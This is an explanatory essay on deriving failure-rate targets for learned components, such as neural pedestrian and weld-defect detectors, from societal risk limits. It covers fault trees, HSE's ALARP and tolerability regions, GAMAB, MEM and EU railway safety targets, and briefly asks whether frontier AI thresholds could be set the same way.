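# Dividing societal risk targets into failure rates for learned components, and whether frontier AI thresholds can be set the same way

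## Risk targets, failure rates and learned components

Safety engineers often start from a limit on harm, such as a number of deaths per year, and divide it among the parts of a machine until each part has a maximum failure rate. They developed this method for hardware such as valves, pumps, relays and aircraft instruments. Cars and aircraft now also contain learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data. One example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Setting a maximum failure rate for such a component takes several steps, most of which introduce an assumption.

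For example, in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It cites current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars as the basis. The other figures in this example are invented. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles, each operating 4,000 hours a year, runs for 400 million hours a year in total, so the limit allows 40 deaths a year across the fleet. The limit for each vehicle is still 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The manufacturer allocates a tenth of that, 10⁻⁸ per hour, to deaths caused by the pedestrian detector missing someone. On average, each vehicle meets one pedestrian an hour whom it would kill if the detector failed, so the detector may fail in at most one in 100 million such encounters.

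The last step converts the limit per encounter into a limit per image. Suppose the camera takes eight images as the vehicle approaches, and the vehicle brakes in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in any one of them. If misses in different images are independent, the detector may miss the pedestrian in one image out of ten, because 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. But if something like a dark coat hides the pedestrian in all eight images whenever it hides them in one, the detector may miss only one image in 100 million. The same limit on road deaths can therefore lead to per-image limits that differ by a factor of ten million.

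### Risk and the units of failure

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) for general readers. The revised edition of 1992 defines risk as "the chance and the consequences taken together". An estimate of risk therefore needs an event, its probability and its severity.

Individual risk is the probability that a hazard will kill a given person in a year. HSE put the individual risk from lightning at 1 in 10 million, and the risk from the more dangerous jobs in an industry such as mining at 1 in 1,000. Traffic at the time killed over 5,000 of Britain's roughly 56 million people a year, or about 1 in 11,000. These figures are averages, and HSE warned that a person's own risk may be higher or lower.

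Societal risk is the frequency of events that kill a given number of people or more. Unlike individual risk, it reflects whether people die one at a time or together. *Societal fatality risk levels* compares a hazard that exposes one person to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death with another that exposes a group of 1,000 people to a 1 in a million chance. Both kill the same number of people over the long run, but people usually find the risk to the group less acceptable. Lightning generally kills one person at a time, whereas more than 2,000 people died when water overtopped a dam in northern Italy in 1963. A limit in deaths per hour, like the Commission's, treats 40 crashes that each kill one person the same as one disaster that kills 40.

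It also averages over situations. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish macroscopic risk, the average harm that a technology does to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single traffic scenario. A vehicle can keep its macroscopic risk under 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and still be very dangerous in a rare scenario.

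For the parts of a system, engineers use different units depending on how the part works. A part in continuous operation, such as a steering motor, gets a failure rate per hour. A part that mostly waits, such as an airbag, gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when something calls on it. Either can be turned into a figure per year:

failures per year = failures per hour × hours of operation per year

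failures per year = probability of failure on demand × demands per year

When the result is far below one, it is also nearly equal to the probability of at least one failure in the year. For example, someone who rides in an automated vehicle for one hour a day spends 365 hours a year in it. At the Commission's rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the rider's yearly risk of death from the vehicle is at most 365 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 27,000. The rider's actual risk would be lower because the Commission's figure also includes deaths of people outside the vehicle.

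Confusing failures per hour with failures per use can produce large errors. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) reproduces a table of safety integrity levels, which are bands of permitted failure rates from an international standard. The strictest level allows 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for a part in continuous operation and 10⁻⁴ failures per use for a part in occasional use. These limits are about equal if the part is needed once a year, because a year has 8,760 hours and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is therefore close to 10⁻⁴ per year. For a part used every hour, 10⁻⁴ failures per use would be ten thousand times worse than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

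Goldman and Tsotsos then compare such limits with the error rate of leading image classifiers, about 1 in 100 on a standard collection of test images. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, and at that error rate a classifier would get 360 of them wrong. Goldman and Tsotsos acknowledge that many of these errors may not be catastrophic and that other parts of the car could catch them. Comparing an error rate per image with a death rate per hour therefore requires an estimate of how often a misclassified image leads to a death.

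### Fault trees and their two gates

The usual tool for those steps is the fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of part failures produce a system failure. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the reasoning as deductive. The analyst assumes that the system has failed in a particular way, then works back to the faults that could have caused it. Two kinds of junction, called gates, connect the faults.

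An OR gate stands where any one failure is enough. For independent failures A and B, the probability that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the last term is one in a million, and the analyst can drop it and simply add. An AND gate stands where all the failures must happen together, and there the probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

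With the same figures the result is one in a million.

Adding is the safer shortcut because it can only overstate the chance of a system failure, whether or not the parts fail independently. Multiplying is correct only if they do, and can otherwise badly understate the chance. When a single cause, like the dark coat in the example above, makes several supposedly separate parts fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

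NASA's handbook illustrates both gates with a pair of parallel amplifiers, using a table rather than a tree. Each amplifier fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes dead (an "open" failure) and the other one carries on. In 5% it short-circuits and takes the whole system down. The remaining 5% covers 28 other faults, which the analyst cautiously counts as fatal too. Adding up all failures of either amplifier gives 2 × 10⁻³, but adding up only those that can bring down the system alone gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth as much. The system also fails if both amplifiers go dead, which is an AND gate. If the two failures are independent, the probability of this is (9 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the second amplifier doesn't protect against.

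An analyst can also read a fault tree from the top down, by fixing a figure for the system and looking for failure probabilities for the parts that would satisfy it. This is called allocation. In the pedestrian example, the detector's one-tenth share came from an OR gate, since a death can follow from the detector or from something else. The eight images formed an AND gate, since the detector failed only if it missed the pedestrian in all of them.

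### Why a fixed network can have a failure probability

Relays from the same batch wear out at different, unpredictable times, but an engineer who watches a few thousand of them can count the failures and state a rate. Software does not wear out, and a programming error is there from the first day and produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions arise. For this reason, aviation does not assign failure probabilities to software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for airborne software intentionally avoid the concept. The guidelines instead call for a more rigorous development process the worse the effects of a failure would be.

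Like conventional software, a trained neural network always produces the same answer for the same image, as long as nobody changes the network. It will repeat a wrong answer every time it is given that image, so it can seem odd to say that the network fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Pai's reply is that the chance lies in the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, but some images are more common than others. Let f be the network, x an input, and P(x) the probability that x turns up in use. Let e(x) be 1 if f gives a wrong answer to x, and 0 if it gives the right one. The failure probability of the network is then

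P(failure) = Σ e(x) × P(x)

with the sum running over all possible inputs. In words, it is the share of inputs in actual use that the network gets wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define practically the same quantity, call it the probability of misclassification per random input, and present it as an extension of the older probability of failure on demand. Their name for P(x) is the operational profile, a term from software engineering for how people will actually use a program.

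Suppose a pedestrian detector misses everyone who crouches beside a parked car at dusk and no one else. In one town, such people make up 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians the vehicle meets, so the detector fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per encounter. In another town, where children play in the street, they make up 1 in 1,000, and the same detector fails ten times as often. A failure rate for a learned component is therefore meaningful only with a description of where and when the component will operate. Pai adds that the figure holds only while the mix of inputs stays stable.

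Redundancy also gives less protection against errors in learned components. When one relay fails, a second relay of the same make will usually still work, but a second copy of a network, given the same image, always gives the same wrong answer. Successive images from a moving car are similar, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how often a detector would miss a stopped car for long enough to cause a crash, treating misses in different images as independent. They accept that this assumption suits only typical cars. With an unusual car, they write, a miss in one image probably means a miss in all the images that follow.

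Salay and colleagues point out that missing a vehicle close ahead may be dangerous while missing a distant one may do no harm, so a safety target should count only the errors that can contribute to a crash.

The failure probability is still hard to find, because the sum runs over every image that the camera could record. Goldman and Tsotsos cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of possible camera images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Engineers have to estimate the sum from a sample, and the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how closely the sample matches what the camera records on the road.

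### Three separate questions

Disputes about numerical safety targets often run together three questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

One question is where the top number comes from. The Commission's 10⁻⁷ is only indicative, and its rules leave the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, objects to this and wants public authorities to set the accepted level of safety. A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding whether a risk may be accepted, with or without a number. Betschinske and colleagues list four principles that the automotive standard ISO 21448 offers as a basis for such a criterion. ALARP is the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good as the existing one. Minimum endogenous mortality ties the limit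 to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Positive risk balance requires an automated system to cause less harm than the human activity it replaces. They note that all four principles need a benchmark, which somebody has to choose.

The risk limit must also be divided among components, and its value doesn't determine their shares. Under a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the pedestrian detector could get a tenth of the total, or a twentieth if other parts got more, and either split could satisfy the same fault tree. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different allocations to find the most practical one, so the choice depends partly on cost and feasibility.

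It can also be hard to show that a system meets its target. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the acceptance criterion from the validation target, which is the test result that would support a claim to have met the criterion. If the limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 100 vehicles driving day and night would take more than eleven years to reach ten million hours, the period in which the limit allows one death.

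Pai's example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign shows why it helps to keep the questions apart. Regulatory guidance sets the overall limit at 10⁻³ per flight hour for failures with minor effects. A fault tree then allocates the sign detector a failure limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai converts this into a maximum 10% chance of missing a sign in each image by treating successive images as independent. He says that successive images of a runway are not independent, but defends the assumption for setting the requirement. He rules it out for verifying that the detector meets the requirement.

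Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A regulator could also set a risk threshold for these, a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, and would then face the same three questions. It could instead use a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

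## Fixed limits and reduction as far as reasonably practicable (ALARP)

British safety law starts from a general duty rather than a numerical limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as another name for this duty. The courts decide what is reasonably practicable in each case, guided mainly by Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) summarises the test in Edwards as weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, does not consider whether a company can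 afford the precaution.

Weighing risk against the expense of precautions sets no upper limit on risk, so an employer could lawfully leave workers in great danger if every precaution were very expensive. HSE added an upper limit in its 1988 document on nuclear power, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. In 2001 it extended the scheme to all workplace hazards.

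### The three regions

HSE built the scheme from rules that regulators had used separately, each with a known fault. Setting the same maximum risk for everyone protects individuals, but can lead to planning for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that waste, but doesn't limit the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology would make furniture makers install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean, even though they don't need it.

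HSE divided risks into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and HSE would rule out the activity unless the operator could reduce the risk or had exceptional reasons for continuing. Below a lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually press for further reduction, although the legal duty continues. Between the limits, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of a benefit but keep it under review and reduce it when they can, whereas people who accept a risk are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is".

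The argument for using both a limit and a duty is that each makes up for the other's faults. An operator who faces only a limit has no reason to improve once the plant meets it, and one who only has to weigh costs might leave a few people in serious danger because protecting them is expensive. With both rules, nobody should bear more than the maximum risk and no cheap precaution should go unused. HSE also argued that people already treat risks this way in their own lives, refusing some, ignoring others and taking precautions against the rest. It published its figures because it believed that the people who bear a risk, not just experts, should judge whether it is tolerable.

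### How HSE argued for the limits

For workers, HSE looked for the highest risk that large groups already accepted. It found annual risks of death around 1 in 1,000 in the more dangerous parts of dangerous industries, among offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced higher risks. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate, but took 1 in 1,000 a year as the upper limit for any substantial group of workers. Over a 40-year working life, that adds up to about a 4% chance of dying on the job.

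HSE thought the limit for members of the public living near a hazardous plant should be at least ten times stricter, and set it at 1 in 10,000 a year, which it noted happened to be about the average risk of dying in traffic. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point, had wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, reasoning that a new station could achieve it.

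The lower limit, 1 in a million a year for workers and public alike, rests on a comparison with risks that people hardly notice. It was about the chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE set it against a background risk of death from all causes of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. (The figure of one in a million also has an older history in regulation.)

HSE conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related work died in accidents, 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE sometimes acted even when the average risk was low. The public's risk of death from gas in the home was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, inside the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks,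 endangering their tenants, many of them young.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

All these limits concern individual risk. HSE added a limit on societal risk for a single major industrial site. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The frequency comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had studied the risk that a group of industrial installations posed to people nearby. HSE estimated that, after safety improvements, the chance of a major accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and according to HSE, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE's explanation of the limit doesn't show how it got from 1,500 casualties, which can include the injured, to 50 deaths.

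A limit for 50 deaths says nothing about accidents that kill 10 or 1,000. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, fills the gap by assuming a straight line through the Canvey point. The line belongs on a graph with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the frequency of accidents that kill N or more, F, up the side. Both scales go up in powers of ten. A slope of minus one means that ten times as many deaths call for a frequency ten times lower:

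F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 1/(100 × N) per year

The limit is then 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, 1 in 10,000 for 100 or more and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 or more. If a site's accidents lay exactly on the line, up to a maximum of 1,000 deaths, they would kill an average of 0.075 people a year, or one every 13 years. Regulators who were especially averse to large disasters would draw a steeper line. In its guidance, HSE mentions research that questioned building in such an aversion, and it defends the slope of minus one by pointing to the pattern of past accidents.

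At 1,500 deaths the line allows a frequency of 1 in 150,000 a year. If all the casualties in the Canvey estimate had been deaths, the risk at Canvey, the site used to set the limit, would have been thirty times what the line allows. The line therefore reflects more than what ministers once tolerated. It also depends heavily on the choice of 50 deaths and of the slope.

HSE used the line cautiously. The guidance called the region above it "uncomfortably high" but told inspectors not to force operators to reduce a risk that was purely societal. In 2001 HSE warned that the Canvey limit applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Extending it to AI catastrophes therefore requires a further argument.

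### What gross disproportion costs

Suppose that a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, and that a new safety system would halve this for 20 years. The number of deaths it would prevent is

1,000 × (1/100,000 − 1/200,000) × 20 = 0.1

To compare this with a price, British officials use the value of preventing a fatality. HSE explains that a value of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 100,000, not that anyone's life is worth £1 million. HSE used that value in 2001 and doubled it for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. The later guidance for chemical sites gives a 2008 figure of about £1.65 million, which makes the safety system's benefit worth £165,000.

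An operator may not stop there, because the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit before the duty ends. HSE expresses this as a factor by which the cost may exceed the benefit. The factor is at least 1 near the bottom of the tolerable region and rises towards the top, where 10 has been a suggested maximum. HSE left open how it should rise in between. A risk of 1 in 100,000 lies halfway between the public's two limits, counting in powers of ten, so a factor of 3 is a reasonable assumption:

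0.1 × £1,650,000 × 3 = £495,000

The operator must install the system if it costs less than this. With a factor of 10, the ceiling would be £1.65 million, and a higher value of preventing a fatality would raise it in proportion. Discounting lowers the ceiling. In 2001 HSE discounted future benefits by 6% a year but increased their value by 4% a year to reflect rising incomes. At those rates, 20 years of protection count as about 16.5 years, and the original ceiling falls to about £408,000.

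### A duty with limits around it

Suppose that two plants each expose 1,000 neighbours to this risk. One can halve it for £300,000 and must do so, while the other would have to spend £3 million and may refuse. The first plant's neighbours then face a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 and the second's stay at 1 in 100,000, yet both plants comply with the law. If a supplier later cuts the second plant's price to £400,000, that plant must buy the system too.

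This makes ALARP awkward for an engineer who needs a figure for the top of a fault tree. A plant designed to meet the upper limit exactly would break the law if cheap improvements remained, while designing to the lower limit could mean spending far more than the law requires. The same problem arises for the automated vehicle, whose rider faced a yearly risk of up to 1 in 27,000 under the European Commission's indicative figure. HSE wrote its limits for industry, but by those limits the rider's risk would be tolerable only if it were ALARP. The manufacturer would still have to add a second sensor to help the pedestrian detector, unless the sensor's cost was grossly disproportionate to the deaths it would prevent.

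British nuclear regulators turned the limits into design figures, and the result has been contentious. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has nine numerical targets, each with an upper level that a new facility should meet and a lower "objective" below which inspectors stop pressing for improvements. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a government taskforce's report, shows how ONR calculated one of the objectives. ONR divided the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year by 5%, the amount a sievert of radiation is normally assumed to add to a person's chance of fatal cancer. This gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year for people outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

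The taskforce complained that companies and inspectors treat these objectives as requirements. Defenders reply that they only mark the point at which inspectors stop asking questions. Both can be right, since a company that wants approval has good reason to aim for that point. But the law requires the company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whether that means going beyond the objective or stopping short of it.

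The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed keeping its radiation dose limits but dropping the duty to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable". Frazin (2026), in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*, reports that supporters of the change find dose limits less subjective than this rule, while opponents say the rule makes plants take every possible measure to reduce exposure. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist quoted by Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, called the rule "a fair idea" but said that in practice it forced companies into increasingly stringent measures. A limit alone would be easier to divide among components, but plants that met it would have no duty to reduce doses further.

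### Weighing a model against an inspector

ALARP can also guide a decision about whether to use a learned component at all. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or unhelpful outputs, counting its benefits as negative harm. They compare it with the risk of existing practice, which is not zero either. For a true state of affairs s and a model m, the risk is

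R(m, s) = Σ cost(o, s) × P(o given s)

The sum is over the model's possible outputs, o. The cost of each output is the cost of the decision it leads to, so a model that nobody acts on carries no risk beyond the expense of developing it.

Their example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They tested it on 246 images and compared three ways of working. An inspector could examine every image, at £350 each. The network could decide alone. Or the network could decide, with an inspector checking whenever it reported a crack or a lack of penetration (missing weld metal). They assumed that inspectors make no mistakes, which they call unrealistic but the hardest standard for the network to beat. These were the expected costs per image, including repairs and failures:

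| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network with inspector's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (small holes) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The network is much cheaper than the inspector for sound welds, especially when an inspector can cancel unnecessary repairs. It is more expensive for defective welds, because a missed defect may lead to an expensive failure and the inspector's checks don't catch defects the network has missed.

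The last row shows how the method treats limited evidence. The network recognised all 60 test welds that lacked penetration, but Di Francesco and colleagues still allow a 1 in 64 chance that it passes such a weld as sound, because their statistical model starts with one assumed result of each of the four possible kinds. Under their assumptions an average failure costs about £97,500, so this chance alone adds about £1,500 to the expected cost per image.

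The best overall method depends on the mix of welds. If the three defects are equally common, the network with an inspector's checks is cheaper than the inspector alone only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues then ask what further testing is worth. Better knowledge of the network's reliability has value only if it might change the operator's choice of method. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, they calculate that perfect knowledge would be worth at most £5,107. They consider model risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

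This rule is more lenient than the one in Edwards. It lets the operator stop spending when costs equal benefits, while gross disproportion would require spending some way beyond that point. Di Francesco and colleagues also ask operators to show that the remaining risk is tolerable, but their weld calculation sets no limit on the risk to any one person. The calculation works well for comparing a model with current practice, but HSE's outer limits would have to be added separately.

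### Who does the sums

The company that would pay for a precaution usually also estimates its cost and benefit, so it has an interest in estimating a high cost and a low risk. Small changes in these inputs greatly affect the result. If the plant in the earlier example underestimated its neighbours' risk tenfold, at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, halving the risk would prevent an estimated 0.01 deaths. The disproportion factor would fall from 3 to 1, and the most that the plant had to spend would fall thirtyfold, from £495,000 to £16,500.

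HSE expects every company to start with relevant good practice before turning to calculation. This means taking the precautions set out in sources such as official codes, government guidance and recognised standards, "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice calls for a guard on a machine's moving parts, the owner can't leave it off on the grounds that people use the machine too briefly to justify the cost. HSE assumes that whoever adopted the practice struck the right balance between cost and risk at the time. Calculation then mostly helps the company decide whether to go further. Even then, in its guidance for chemical sites, HSE expects the company to list what more it could do and explain why it hasn't done it. The company can't count the extra cost of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would do, and it must subtract any savings from the measure, such as fewer lost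 working days.

This is a good answer for a mature industry, where a company cannot use an optimistic estimate to drop a precaution that its competitors already take. But it depends on somebody keeping good practice up to date, and critics of nuclear regulation say that good practice only gets stricter. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* describes how some ONR inspectors challenged the fuel-handling arrangements in a Japanese reactor design. They cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

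The taskforce wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. It points out that the courts have been inconsistent, and that Lord Mance, in a Supreme Court judgment, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. In March 2026 the UK government agreed to define proportionality in regulations and to review tolerable risk in the nuclear sector, but said the review would not consider changing HSE's general limits. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* at the end of September that the work on risk definitions was more than 90 days late. If the new test removed the bias towards safety altogether, the ceiling in the worked example would fall from £495,000 to £165,000.

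For a learned component in a new use, there may be no good practice to start from. HSE accepted in 2001 that this would happen with new or little-studied hazards, where it falls back on assessing the risks and comparing the options. The company's own estimates then matter much more, including its estimate of how often the component fails. HSE was wary of such estimates for conventional software, and in 1992 considered about 1 failure in 10,000 demands the lowest failure rate anyone could justifiably claim.

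## No worse than existing systems (GAMAB and minimum endogenous mortality)

To apply ALARP, a company must estimate costs and put a value on preventing a death. Two rules from continental European railways require neither step. GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), bases its standard on the safety of an existing system. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) bases its standard on the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

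France has made GAMAB law for metros, tramways and other guided public transport. The French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as systems that do a comparable job. The comparison covers passengers, staff and third parties. French officials now write "équivalent" instead of "aussi bon" and call the rule GAME, but the idea is the same.

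The argument for GAMAB is that people already live with the existing system, so they have no reason to refuse a new one that is no more dangerous. According to Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides *Risk Assessment 4. Risk acceptance criteria*, criteria based on current technology assume that risks accepted in the past, even if only implicitly, should be acceptable in the future.

### What "globally" allows

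Because the comparison is global, risk may rise in one part of the system if it drops by at least as much elsewhere. Suppose an old metro line averages six deaths a century from falls onto the track and two from closing doors. A new line with glass screens along the platforms might average one death from falls and four from doors. The new line would pass because total deaths would drop from eight to five, even though door deaths would double.

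STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, restricts such trades in its guide to the rule, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). Designers may not offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires, which can kill many people at once, with fewer accidents to individuals, such as pedestrians hit by trams. STRMTG cites the severity of the larger accidents and the public's aversion to them.

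Designers also get no credit for attracting people away from the roads. The International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics* cites European Commission work from 2019 that put the risk to train passengers at about 0.09 deaths per billion kilometres, and the risk to car occupants at around 28 times as much, or about 2.5. A new line five times as dangerous as the average railway would save about two lives for every billion kilometres that its passengers would otherwise have travelled by car, but it would fail the French test. STRMTG argues that counting these savings would inevitably lower the safety of future lines. That fear is reasonable, but if the stricter standard delays the line or makes it unaffordable, people will keep travelling by car.

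### Twice the passengers

Applying GAMAB requires a unit of comparison, which the phrase "globally at least as good" doesn't specify. Suppose an old line carries 10 million passengers a year and averages one passenger death every ten years, or one per 100 million journeys. Its replacement will carry 20 million a year.

| What stays constant | Deaths per year on the new line | Risk per journey |
|---|---|---|
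| Risk per passenger journey | 0.2 | 1 in 100 million |
| Total deaths | 0.1 | 1 in 200 million |

The new line must be twice as safe per journey to keep the total the same. Any failure rates engineers derive from the comparison will differ by the same factor of two.

Holding the risk per journey constant keeps each passenger as safe as before. Holding total deaths constant would make the limit depend on how passengers are divided between lines. Two new lines, each with 10 million passengers, would each be allowed the old total of 0.1 deaths a year, but a single line carrying the same 20 million people would also be allowed only 0.1. However, the public may react to the total. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes a car model whose technical failures would kill 0.01 people a year if the maker sold 1,000 cars, and 100 a year if it sold 10 million. The risk to each owner is the same, but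 100 deaths a year may cause an outcry. Neither measure works well for people outside the train, because the danger to a pedestrian at a crossing depends more on the number of trains than on how many passengers they carry.

The limit also depends on which years are used to set it. Eurostat counted 683 deaths in EU railway accidents in 2021, 841 in 2023 and 750 in 2024. A limit based on the 2023 total would be 23% looser than one based on 2021. A single line has far fewer deaths, so its true average is harder to estimate. If a line has had one death in ten years, the 95% confidence interval for its true average runs from one death in about 400 years to one in about two.

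### A small addition to the lowest death rate

MEM needs no earlier system. Haugen and Rausand, who describe it as a German rule for transport, derive the limit as follows. In developed countries, the risk of death is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, at a rate set at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system must not raise this rate significantly, and the largest permitted increase is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is one twentieth of it:

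(2 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

One twentieth makes sense if a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, because together they could then add no more than the minimum endogenous mortality rate. The rule is attractive because it sets the same limit for every technology and bases that limit on the people at the lowest risk of death. An increase in the death rate that would be too small to notice among 80-year-olds is noticeable among ten-year-olds.

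The European railway standard *EN 50126-2:2017* describes MEM, GAME and ALARP in an informative annex, which users don't have to follow. The standard sets no safety targets. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is therefore a convention that an engineer may adopt.

It is also an old convention. In the European Union, roughly 1 in 10,000 children of this age now die each year from all causes. Repeating the sum with that rate halves the limit:

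(1 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000 a year

The limit could be even lower, depending on which deaths count. Haugen and Rausand define endogenous deaths as those due to "technological facts", including work, machines, transport and sport, although the word suggests natural causes and people often describe the rule that way. If such deaths made up a fifth of the current total, the starting rate would be 2 in 100,000 and the limit 1 in a million, a tenth of the usual figure. But Haugen and Rausand give the starting rate as a fixed value, so in practice the limit doesn't tighten as childhood becomes safer.

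The usual MEM limit is ten times below HSE's upper limit for the public and ten times above its lower one. A British operator at that level would still have to look for reasonably practicable improvements, which MEM alone does not require. The automated vehicle from the earlier example would not meet the MEM limit. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a rider reaches the limit after 100 hours a year, and someone who rides for an hour a day could face almost four times the permitted risk.

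MEM can also be much more lenient than GAMAB. A commuter who makes 500 journeys a year on the old railway line has a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000. MEM would allow the new line to double that risk, while GAMAB, applied per journey, would allow no increase.

### Three routes in European railway law

The EU's common safety method for railways makes comparison with an existing system one of three ways to justify a risk. The method, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), requires a risk assessment for every significant change to a railway. The company proposing the change chooses which of the three to use, or combines several, and the independent assessor may not impose one.

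The company can follow a code of practice that the railway industry widely recognises. If the code covers a hazard, the company can treat the risk as acceptable without further analysis. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), a paper by a railway safety consultant, gives the example of a new train whose brakes achieve the deceleration required by law. A company that departs from the code has to show that its alternative is at least as safe. German engineers call this requirement *mindestens gleiche Sicherheit*, according to *Different types of risk analysis* (2018).

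The company can instead compare the change with a reference system already in use. The two must have similar functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions. Where they differ, the company must show at least the same level of safety or add further protection.

Companies use explicit risk estimation for hazards that neither of these covers, or they may choose it from the start. They estimate how often an accident will happen and how severe it will be, in numbers or words, and compare the result with criteria from EU or national law.

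### Targets for single functions

For one kind of explicit estimate, the law does supply numbers. An amendment of 2015 added design targets for technical systems, which apply to each function whose failure could lead directly to a fatal accident:

- at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if the accident would typically affect many people and kill several
- at most 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour if it would typically affect very few people and kill at least one

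"Directly" means nothing else has to fail first. If a separate barrier could still prevent the accident, the company may use a less demanding target, provided overall safety is the same.

The stricter target allows one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to run that many hours. But the target covers a single function, and if each train had 50 such functions, the fleet could have one potentially catastrophic failure every four years. The less strict target has the same value as the Commission's target for automated vehicles, 10⁻⁷, but it limits failures of one function rather than deaths from the whole vehicle.

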